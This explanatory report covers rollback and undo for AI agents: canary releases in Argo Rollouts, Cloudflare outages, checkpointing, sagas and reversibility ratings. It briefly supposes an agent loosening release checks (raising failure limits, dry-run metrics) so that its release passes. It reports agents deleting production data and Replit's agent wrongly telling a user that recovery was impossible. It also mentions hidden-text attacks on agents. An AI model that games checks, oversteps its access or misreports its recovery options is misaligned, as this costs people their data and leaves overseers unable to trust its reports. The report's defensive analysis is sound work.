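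Blue-green deployment starts a full copy of the new version with no users on it, tests it, and then switches everyone over at once. A fault that the tests miss therefore affects every user, not just 5% of them. Rolling back is almost instant while the old copy is still running. Argo Rollouts, an open-source release controller for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many servers), keeps the old copy for only 30 seconds by default, according to its *FAQ*. After that, the old version has to go through the normal release procedure again. A team can choose a longer period, and probably should, since many faults take more than 30 seconds to show.

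A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. A team can install new code with its flag off, turn the flag on for a few users and turn it off again within seconds, without reinstalling anything. The program then contains both the old and the new behaviour, and the team also has to test that turning the flag off works.

### How Argo Rollouts stops a release

Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* includes an example of a canary release for a small web service. The controller raises the new version's share of traffic by 20 percentage points every ten minutes. It uses data from Prometheus, a monitoring system, to check that at least 95% of requests succeed.

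1. At the start, the controller sends 20% of traffic to the new version. It doesn't measure anything yet, because the example delays the analysis until the next increase.
2. After ten minutes it raises the share to 40% and begins measuring every five minutes.
3. Each result below 95% counts as a failure. The share keeps rising on schedule while the number of failures stays within the limit.
4. If there are too many failures, the controller aborts the release, cuts the new version's share to zero and marks the release "Degraded".
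5. If the new version gets through every increase, the controller ends the analysis and treats the release as successful.

The example sets the failure limit to three, but the documentation is inconsistent about whether the third or fourth failure aborts the release. If the first measurement comes as soon as the analysis starts, a version that fails every check will run for 20 to 25 minutes, and its share may reach 60%, which is a lot of users for a canary. A team can start with a smaller share and allow fewer failures. The controller allows none by default.

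The choice of metric also affects how soon the check catches a faulty release. The example's query appears to count every request to the service, including those that the old version answers. Suppose the new version fails one request in ten and the old version never fails. When the new version receives 40% of requests, 96% of all requests still succeed and the release passes. It first fails the check at 60%, when the overall success rate drops to 94%. Measuring the new version separately avoids this delay. Argo Rollouts can also start a fresh copy of the old version next to the canary and compare the two, so that a problem affecting both, such as an outage at a payment company, doesn't look like a fault in the release.

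When a result is neither a pass nor a failure, the controller pauses the release until a person decides. Missing data is riskier because a team can configure the check to pass when the monitoring system returns nothing. This stops quiet periods from blocking releases, but it also lets through a release that breaks the monitoring. If a blue-green deployment has a time limit for switching, the controller marks a test still unfinished at the limit as successful and moves all users to the new version.

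Teams often keep these settings in the same place as the program's code, so an agent may be able to edit them. If its release keeps failing, the agent could raise the failure limit or put a metric in "dry-run" mode, in which the controller records failures but ignores them. As with deletion flags, the check is much stronger if the agent can't change it.

An agent could also misread the situation after a rollback. Argo Rollouts restores the old version on the servers but doesn't change Git, where the team's files still specify the faulty version. An agent that relies on those files would think the faulty version was live and would probably build its next change on top of the fault. The release status is also misleading. In the sample output in OpenShift's *Getting started with Argo Rollouts*, the release is marked "Degraded" after an abort, although the controller has gone back to the stable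 version. An agent asked to clear that status might release the faulty version again.

### How many errors it takes to notice

A canary check must distinguish a bad release from random variation in errors, using a small sample. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a minute and sends 5% of them to the canary, which therefore receives 500 requests in ten minutes. If the normal error rate is 0.5%, a healthy version will average 2.5 errors in that time, while a bad version with a 2% error rate will average 10.

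The actual number of errors varies by chance. If errors are independent and their average number is λ, the probability of exactly k errors is close to λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, the Poisson distribution. Adding the probabilities for every k at or above a given threshold shows how often each version would reach it.

| Roll back at | False alarms with a healthy version | Bad versions caught |
|---|---|---|
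| 5 errors | 11% | 97% |
| 7 errors | 1.4% | 87% |
| 9 errors | 0.1% | 67% |

A threshold of seven errors is a reasonable compromise. It stops about one healthy release in 70 and misses about one bad release in eight. Waiting longer can improve either figure or both. With 20 minutes and a threshold of 11 errors, false alarms stay at 1.4% and the check catches 99% of bad versions. However, 5% of users then have the bad version for another ten minutes, which causes about ten more failed requests. The same version would cause 20 failed requests a minute if it were released to everyone.

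False alarms are more common in practice than in the table because real errors can come in clusters. One customer who reloads a broken page ten times produces ten errors. Repeating the check also adds false alarms. If one failed check is enough to stop a release, five independent checks with a 1.4% false alarm rate each will stop about 7% of healthy releases. This is one reason to require several failed measurements before a rollback.

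Repeated releases make a bad version more likely to get through. A bad version has a 13% chance of passing the seven-error check. If an agent treats the rollback as a fluke and releases the same version twice more, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is about 34%. A team can prevent this by blocking any version that the controller has already rejected, at least until a person has looked at it.

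At a tenth of the traffic, the canary receives only 50 requests in ten minutes. A healthy version averages 0.25 errors and a bad one averages 1. A threshold of two errors gives a false alarm 2.6% of the time and catches only 26% of bad versions. To get back to 500 requests, the team could wait 100 minutes or send half its users to the canary. Flagger's *How it works*, the documentation for a similar controller, gives an example of another remedy, a load-testing program that sends artificial requests to the canary, but this only reveals faults in the pages the program requests.

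Rare failures are hard to catch even on a busy service. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the canary's 500 requests have only a 5% chance of including one, and a single extra error wouldn't stand out. Once everyone has the new version, the same fault causes 144 failures a day, adding 2% to the 7,200 daily errors the service already has.

Some faults don't produce errors. Suppose an agent's change hides the checkout button at the online shop that takes 40 orders an hour. Every page still loads, and the only sign is that orders stop. A healthy canary with 5% of customers would average two orders an hour, and would go ten minutes without one 72% of the time. The canary would have to go 90 minutes without an order before the shop could rule out chance with 95% confidence. With half its customers on the new version, the shop would need only nine minutes, but it would lose ten times as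 many sales per minute.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a program doesn't reverse what the program has already done. If the faulty version deleted or rewrote data, the old version starts up with the damaged data, and the team has to repair the database separately. A rollback also can't recall e-mails that the faulty version sent with the wrong delivery date. A canary release, which sends only a small share of requests to the new version, doesn't necessarily limit the damage to data. One request can change every price in a table, so a canary that handles 5% of requests may still damage all of the data.

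An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for other organisations' websites, shows how long this kind of repair can take. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automated task meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. A bug left one value empty in the task's request for the list, so the server returned every customer's blocks. The task began deleting them at 17:56, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then, Cloudflare had stopped announcing about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks to the rest of the internet, and people couldn't reach the services that used them.

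Stopping the task did not restore what it had already deleted. Some customers could announce their addresses again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and engineers had restored about 800 blocks by around 20:20. For the other 300 or so, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring those at 23:03, more than four hours after the deletions stopped. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service lost its addresses, reported an outage of about three and a quarter hours. It had tried to restore the addresses from the dashboard, but the option was unavailable.

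As far as Cloudflare reports, no AI was involved, but an agent could easily write such a task. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove addresses, but not the task running on its own. A canary that sent only some visitors' requests to the new version wouldn't have helped, because the task ran in the background. The damage stayed at about a quarter of the blocks only because the task deleted them gradually. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, which halts changes that happen too quickly or too widely. This would suit agents too, because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular command.

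### Expand-and-contract database changes

A rollback can also fail because the old program misreads data that was changed for the new one. Suppose the shop stores prices in euros and asks an agent to store them in cents. The quickest way is to multiply every value in the price column by 100 and release a program that expects cents. But during a canary release, both versions use the same database. The old version, which still serves 95% of customers, would show a €20 shirt at €2,000. The new version would sell more shirts than the old one, so a controller that compared sales would widen the release. Rolling back would put every customer on the version with the wrong prices.

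The expand-and-contract method avoids this by adding the new structure first, moving the program over to it, and removing the old structure last. Each version of the program has to work with the database both before and after the next step. Argo Rollouts' documentation gives similar advice about services that depend on each other, because the controller doesn't track these dependencies and rolls back each service separately.

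| Step | Change | Can the shop go back one version? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column for cents | Yes, the old program ignores it |
| 2 | Release a program that writes both columns and reads euros | Yes, the euro column is up to date |
| 3 | Copy existing prices into the cents column | Yes, no program reads that column yet |
| 4 | Release a program that reads cents and writes both columns | Yes, the euro column is still up to date |
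| 5 | Release a program that uses only cents | Yes, but going back two versions would show old prices |
| 6 | Delete the euro column | No, the previous program needs it |

If the shop goes back to the old program after step 2, it has to copy the prices again before continuing, because the old program doesn't update the cents column. Only step 6 destroys anything, and by then the shop should have used the cents column long enough to find any mistakes.

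The method takes three releases instead of one, so busy teams are tempted to skip it. An agent can easily do the extra work, so a team can reasonably require agents to use the method. But an agent could also complete all six steps in an afternoon, leaving almost no time to discover a mistake before it deletes the old column. A team could let the agent carry out the first four steps, then require a person to approve the last two some weeks later.

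### Changes that skip the stages

Progressive delivery protects only against changes that go through the release system. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS accidents and the Prisma wipe, agents ran commands directly against live systems. Those commands took full effect at once, and there was no earlier version of a program to go back to.

Agents can instead propose infrastructure changes as pull requests, sets of edits that someone can review before merging them into the main copy of the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers about 38,600 such requests from agents and 199,000 from people. The median request changed 71 lines if it came from a person, 247 if it came from an agent and disclosed this, and 302 if it came from an agent and didn't. Larger changes are harder to review, and harder to roll back because they are more likely to mix good edits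 with bad ones. When Terraform applies a merged change, it changes everything in the plan in a single run unless the team has divided its systems into stages.

Changes to settings often skip staged rollout too, even at companies that release software carefully. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory limit for inspecting web requests when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a separate settings system, which sends updates to every server within seconds.

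The change used a kill switch, a kind of feature flag for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Engineers had used it many times, but never on this type of rule. On Cloudflare's older servers, it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47, sites that met certain conditions returned only errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

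Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, but staff didn't reverse the change until 09:11. The reversal took only one minute to reach every server, so the outage lasted 25 minutes mainly because people had to find the cause and act. An automatic rollback on the first group of servers could probably have kept the outage very small.

Three weeks earlier, an automatic update to Cloudflare's bot detection system had also spread everywhere at once and caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) contrasts these settings updates, which were not released in stages, with the company's software releases. New software goes first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system can reverse a release without human help. Recovery was also slow in both outages because staff couldn't get into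 some of the tools they needed. In the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their own settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. A rollback tool may likewise be unavailable if it depends on the system it is meant to repair.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of May 2026 describes the solution, Snapstone, which bundles settings into packages and releases them in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. Cloudflare expects the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Smaller teams can get part of this protection from existing tools. Flagger, for example, starts a canary release when a program's code, settings or stored passwords change. This protection works only if agents can't send settings to the servers by another route.

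### Rollback in teams that use AI

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is the best-known evidence on whether rollback helps teams that work with AI. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also more instability, which DORA measures by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to incidents.

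The survey also asked how often people used the rollback features of their version control system, which records successive versions of the code. The link between AI use and team performance was stronger when people used these features more often. Where rollback use was lowest, DORA found no substantiated benefit from AI for team performance. More frequent rollback didn't directly reduce instability. DORA suspects that rollback helps teams cope with the larger changes AI produces by making it easier to undo the ones that go wrong.

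DORA's survey is weaker evidence for automated rollback than it may seem, because undoing a change in version control is different from a controller moving users back to an old version. Respondents also rated their own team's performance, and DORA describes its results as comparisons rather than causal effects. Well-run teams may simply be better at using both AI and version control. Google Cloud's claim that frequent rollback "boosts the performance of AI-assisted teams" goes further than the survey supports. A later guide to the same practices, introduced by Park, draws on the same survey, so it isn't independent support.

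Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports less encouraging results from the company's own 2026 study, which used two years of activity data from more than 4,000 teams. The study found no evidence that having strong engineering practices before adopting AI protected organisations from a decline in quality as they used more AI. Faros AI sells tools for analysing such data, and the finding covers engineering practice in general rather than rollback.

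*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from agents and people in public projects for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. People choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have had easier ones.

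The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. Kraishan searched later commits to each pull request's most-edited file for messages that mentioned a revert. In a frequently edited file, such a message may refer to someone else's work. The search also misses faulty code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that fixed faults in merged requests from agents and people, and used human reviewers and an AI judge to confirm these fixes. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged requests and 2.34% of people's had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

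The two results are compatible, because developers can repair a change without removing it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) summarises another study in which agents' code similarly lasted about as long as people's but needed more corrections. All of this evidence comes from merged public code, mostly from 2025 and written with older models. Merging isn't the same as releasing to users, so these studies don't show how often agents' changes cause rollbacks in production.

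The timing of fixes suggests a limit on what automated rollback can catch. Only about half of the confirmed fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. A one-hour canary check would have finished long before most of those faults came to light, and by the time they did, the team would usually have released other changes on top of the faulty one.

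## Checkpoints, compensating actions and reversibility ratings for agents

A release system can't roll back commands that an agent runs directly, such as those that deleted production data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. But those commands usually pass through a harness, the program that carries a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. A team can use the harness to prepare for mistakes in three ways. The harness can save the system's state before each action. It can record a compensating action that would offset the original, such as a cancellation for a booking. Or it can let the agent carry out actions rated easy to undo and ask a person about the rest.

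One job may need checkpoints, compensating actions and reversibility ratings. Suppose an agent at the online shop handles a returned shirt by editing the returns log, refunding €20 to the customer's card and e-mailing the customer. If the agent picked the wrong customer, the shop can undo the edit by restoring a saved copy of the log, but it has to ask for the €20 back and cannot unsend the e-mail.

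### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint saves an agent's work at one moment so that the agent can return to that point. It can include the agent's context (the text the model works from) and the files and data the agent has been changing. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that software can always roll back the context but only partly roll back the outside world.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores the context and the files together:

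1. Each time the model is about to choose its next step, AgentRewind saves the context and records any changes to files in the agent's working folder.
2. If the agent gets stuck, it asks to rewind and picks a checkpoint from a list that summarises each step.
3. The agent writes a note about what it tried and what went wrong.
4. AgentRewind restores the folder and the context, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

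The team tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that depend on the same files. After each attempt, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. With GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The team also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
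| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the restored context describes the files as they were at the checkpoint, while the folder still contains the changes the agent made afterwards. A product that lets people return to an earlier point in a conversation should therefore make clear whether it restores the files too.

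In one task, the agent had the kind of accident that checkpoints suit best. It had to preserve six deliberately broken test files, but it overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. Without rewinding, the agent made new broken files whose contents didn't match the originals, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake, rewound to just before it, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

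The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main tests, the agent also received a signal from the environment when it had failed, which rarely happens after an accident in production. These figures count finished tasks, not repaired damage, and *UndoBench* (2026) measures the ability to finish a task separately from the ability to repair damage.

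AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so changes to a database or an outside service remain. A database branch could extend the checkpoint to the agent's data, but not to other companies' systems.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Compensating actions come from database research. A long transaction can hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that finished.

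Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a car. The system cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards in case a later step depends on an earlier one. Cancelling may not undo everything. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held its last room.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this pattern to groups of AI agents. A language model plans the task and chooses a compensating action for each step. If a step fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order and may then make a new plan.

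The most informative test comes from Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. They had built a rival system and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so their results may not be entirely fair to SagaLLM. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the repaired SagaLLM succeeded in 97% of airline runs, 98% of retail runs and 100% of telecom runs, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent.

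However, the benchmark also counts a run as successful if the agent hands the customer to a person without leaving anything half-done. In telecom, SagaLLM completed the customer's request in only 2% of runs, though handing over cleanly is still much better than leaving an account half-changed.

SagaLLM had more trouble with failures that the task description hadn't mentioned. In one test, it had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down permanently. When Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits on planning and text, it went through ten rounds of replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. In production, each of those could have been a real cancellation or refund. Limiting the number of compensating actions per task would be a sensible precaution.

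RAC, a recovery system for AI agents, has the harness handle recovery instead of asking the model to plan it. The harness logs every tool call. When a call fails, the harness retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each call, using recorded details such as a booking's confirmation number. It then tells the agent what it has undone. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, similarly keeps a stack of past actions to undo.

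RAC completed 99% of the telecom runs, but it was less reliable on a task designed to need compensation. An agent had to book separate flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. These runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a log and a list of compensating actions don't guarantee a clean result.

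RAC looks for compensating actions in the developer's settings and the tool's own description, and then queries a language model. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. This is risky because the tools with no compensating action include those whose effects are hardest to reverse. RAC could skip a sent e-mail during a rollback as if there were nothing to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes deciding in advance which actions can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group.

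### Outside effects and repeated actions

Backups and compensating actions can do little once the effects of a mistake, such as a leaked customer list, reach people outside the organisation. If an agent sends an e-mail by mistake, the organisation can only send a correction. It can often refund a mistaken charge, but the refund won't reverse what happened in the meantime, such as a rent payment that failed because the customer's account was empty.

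Delaying these effects is often the best protection. Brown and Patterson's mail server held back notices of failed delivery for hours so that an operator could fix the cause first. A team could hold an agent's e-mails in an outbox for ten minutes, or have the agent reserve a card payment and collect the money later. Zhai and colleagues also suggest doing the irreversible steps last.

Restoring a checkpoint can cause harm if the agent then repeats an action that affected an outside system. Suppose the shop's agent refunds €20 and then hits an error, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the refund. The restored context doesn't mention the refund, so the agent pays it again. *Always-On Agents* notes that the model may word the second request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as new. A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent had already used up.

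AgentRewind restores the steps before a checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. The risk is that the agent may repeat steps it took after the checkpoint, such as issuing a refund. The note about the failed attempt might mention the refund, but preventing a second payment shouldn't depend on that note.

A more reliable method is to give each outside action a fixed identifier, such as "refund for return 318". If a payment service supports these identifiers and receives the same one twice, it returns the first result without paying again. The identifier has to come from the task, because one the agent makes up after the restore would not match the original. Any record of used identifiers also has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it.

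A log kept by the harness isn't enough, because the harness can crash after a payment goes through but before it writes the log entry. The log then can't show whether the customer has the money. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes systems that solve this by saving a record of completion together with the change itself, so that either both are saved or neither is.

Research on these problems is recent and fairly thin. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. The share was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. The count includes systems that correct a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. According to the survey, the last kind is the rarest. It found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it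 required. The survey covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

### Rating actions before they run

It helps to identify irreversible actions before an agent takes them. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before allowing it. A person first records which tools can reverse which others, under what conditions and with what loss.

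POLAR gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in the entry. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), so a cancellation with full confidence and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9. An irreversible action scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80, so a single irreversible step is enough to block it.

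On τ²-bench, POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of customer service. It raised the airline scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It often lowered retail scores. GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because the gate blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One reduced version recognised no way to undo any airline change, so it blocked nearly all of them. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that POLAR is better than a simple rule that blocks changes, or that it prevents harm.

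Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes instead of a score, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
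| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys data for good or has another effect that nobody can reverse | Never act without explicit approval |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three requirements. First, the agent or another system must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the shop's agent cuts the price of a €20 shirt to €2 and a customer buys one, the action fails the third requirement, however good the backup is.

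The same action can belong to different reversibility classes in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether people could recover unsaved text after closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Their system treats unknown tools as irreversible by default. It can reclassify an edit to a private file as restorable if the harness confirms that it saved a copy first.

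They published draft ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. By these ratings, 57% of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible and 15% are restorable.

MCP has labels for whether a tool only reads data or may destroy something, but none for whether an action is compensable. Among 481 tools with comparable labels, the MCP labels put 118 in a different class than the draft ratings did. In 20 cases, the MCP labels would have let the agent proceed without the approval that the draft ratings required.

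The draft ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and gave a class to 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools, and were stricter for 67 and less strict for six. He disagreed most about the tools rated restorable, the class that matters most for letting agents act alone, and kept only 1 of the 31 in that class. Under the draft, agents could use 65 of the sampled tools without asking, but he moved 36 of those into classes that require approval.

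Waghmare and Sufi don't treat either set of ratings as correct. Part of the disagreement is about what the classes should cover, such as whether a change that also sends someone a notification counts as a disclosure. But a team can't safely use a rating to skip approval if two readings of the same definitions differ half the time.

### Whether ratings reduce the number of approvals

One hope for these ratings is that agents will interrupt people less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They counted where two rules would have made the agent stop and ask, without running it again. One rule has the agent ask before every write. The other, their session guard, uses the classes and also checks for leaks. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination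 is on an approved list.

Some runs contained attacks that used hidden text to try to make the agent do something harmful. In 29 of the successful attacks, the researchers could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
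| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Session guard with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

The session guard covered 11 more attack actions and required nine more approvals, which is a good tradeoff. It covered all 11 only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible leak, since the address can carry private data. But the guard did not reduce approvals for harmless work. In 1,196 of the 1,209 harmless runs, it required as many approvals as the rule for writes, and saving copies of files removed only one approval.

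The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. The runs covered banking, messaging, travel, office work and customer service, where many changes affect other people. An agent editing code in its own folder would make more restorable changes, so ratings might save more approvals there.

### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Restoring a file, like switching to a restored database, can erase good work done after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, sometimes added a second person's edit, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. They compared three undo methods on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for every version.

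| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

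The first method restores a file identical to the original, so it passes a test that only compares the two. A team testing its undo function therefore also has to check that later work survives.

A three-way merge combines the changes made in two versions of a file since a common starting point. An ordinary merge, which starts from the original, would keep the agent's mistake, such as the deletion of the shop's 300 orders. To undo the mistake, the merge has to start from the agent's version instead. It then treats the return to the original as one change and a colleague's new paragraph as another, and applies both.

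Restoring the whole file is fine if only the agent can write to it. For shared files, the safest simple rule is to restore only if nothing has changed since the agent's edit, but on a busy file this will often leave the mistake for a person to fix. A merge can undo more mistakes without a person's help, but it compares text, not meaning. If a colleague's new paragraph relies on a figure that the agent got wrong, the merge will remove the figure and keep the paragraph.

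The same problem appeared in SQLite, a small database program. After an agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased that row.

Changing individual rows back worked better. Suppose the agent has cut the price of a shirt from €20 to €2. The undo command can check that the price is still €2 before setting it back to €20. If a colleague has since changed it to €18, the command does nothing. This is like restoring a file only if it is unchanged, but the check covers just one row, so changes elsewhere in the table don't block the undo. The harness has to save the old price beforehand because the database's ROLLBACK command can't undo a change once it is committed.

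In Git, a command to undo "the last commit" (a saved set of changes) removed a contributor's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, because the contributor had committed after the agent. The contributor's file was still on disk. Checking whose commit came last prevented the mistake.

All these tests used small, artificial files and databases, and nobody made changes while a restore was running. In real use, someone could save a file between the harness checking it and writing the old version back. The row-by-row method largely avoids this because the database checks and changes the price in one command.

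AgentRewind restores the whole working folder, so it would probably erase the work of anyone else using that folder. Giving each agent its own copy avoids this. When agents have to share a system, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes. For example, if one agent reserves stock and another ships it, cancelling the reservation doesn't bring the stock back.

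### Whether reversible actions need less supervision

There is a reasonable argument for letting agents take reversible actions without asking. People have limited attention and approve most prompts, so it makes sense to save prompts for actions that nobody can undo. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", because reversible steps make it easier to change course.

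The researchers tested this with simulated tasks in which users changed their instructions partway through. The agent returned to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instructions. It did about as well as an agent that started over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. But the researchers had labelled every tool in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong.

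Reversible actions can also do serious harm before anyone reverses them. Suppose an agent turns off a feature flag, which hides the shop's checkout button. Someone can turn the flag back on in a second, but if nobody notices for three hours, the shop loses about 120 orders. Sending an e-mail with a spelling mistake is irreversible but hardly matters. If the agent needed approval only for irreversible actions, it would have to ask before sending the e-mail but could hide the button without asking.

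Such a rule leaves out part of the expected harm from an action, which is roughly p × (h × t + L), where p is the chance of a mistake, h is the harm per hour, t is the hours until someone undoes it, and L is the harm that remains afterwards. Reversibility mainly reduces L. For the checkout button, L is close to zero but h × t is 120 orders, so even a 1% chance of a mistake loses an average of 1.2 orders per action.

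The rating systems treat this case differently. Zhai and colleagues give setting a flag as an example of a fully reversible action. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3, so under their rule an agent would ask before hiding the button. They also say that reversibility can't replace a judgement of how severe an action's effects could be.

The number of actions matters too. An agent that doesn't need approval could make 10,000 small, reversible edits overnight. If other people have since worked on the same records and someone needs a minute to check each edit before undoing it, the clean-up takes about 167 hours.

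Wrong ratings weaken the argument further, because a rating that is too lenient lets the agent do permanent damage without asking, while one that is too strict only wastes someone's time on a prompt. Kang and colleagues warn that POLAR can rate an action too leniently if its records list a way to undo the action but omit an irreversible effect.

The case for less supervision is strongest when an agent works on its own copy of the files or data, with automatic checkpoints and no way to send anything outside. Nobody else's work is at risk, and mistakes do little harm before they're undone. In shared production systems, an undo command isn't enough to justify letting the agent act alone. Waghmare and Sufi would also require a saved earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for later work and no irreversible effects outside the system. A team can test much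 of this by using the agent's own account to undo a sample of its actions while a colleague edits the same files.

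## How well agents repair the damage they cause

An undo function helps only if the person dealing with the accident knows it works. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

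Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the advice could have done more harm than the deletion, because the copies might have expired while he believed it. People make this mistake too, as Crane did when he thought PocketOS's backups were gone. Such claims are fairly easy to check by looking up the platform's recovery options and trying one on a separate copy. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

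Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation makes another such accident less likely, but none of the changes makes the agent's advice after an accident more reliable.

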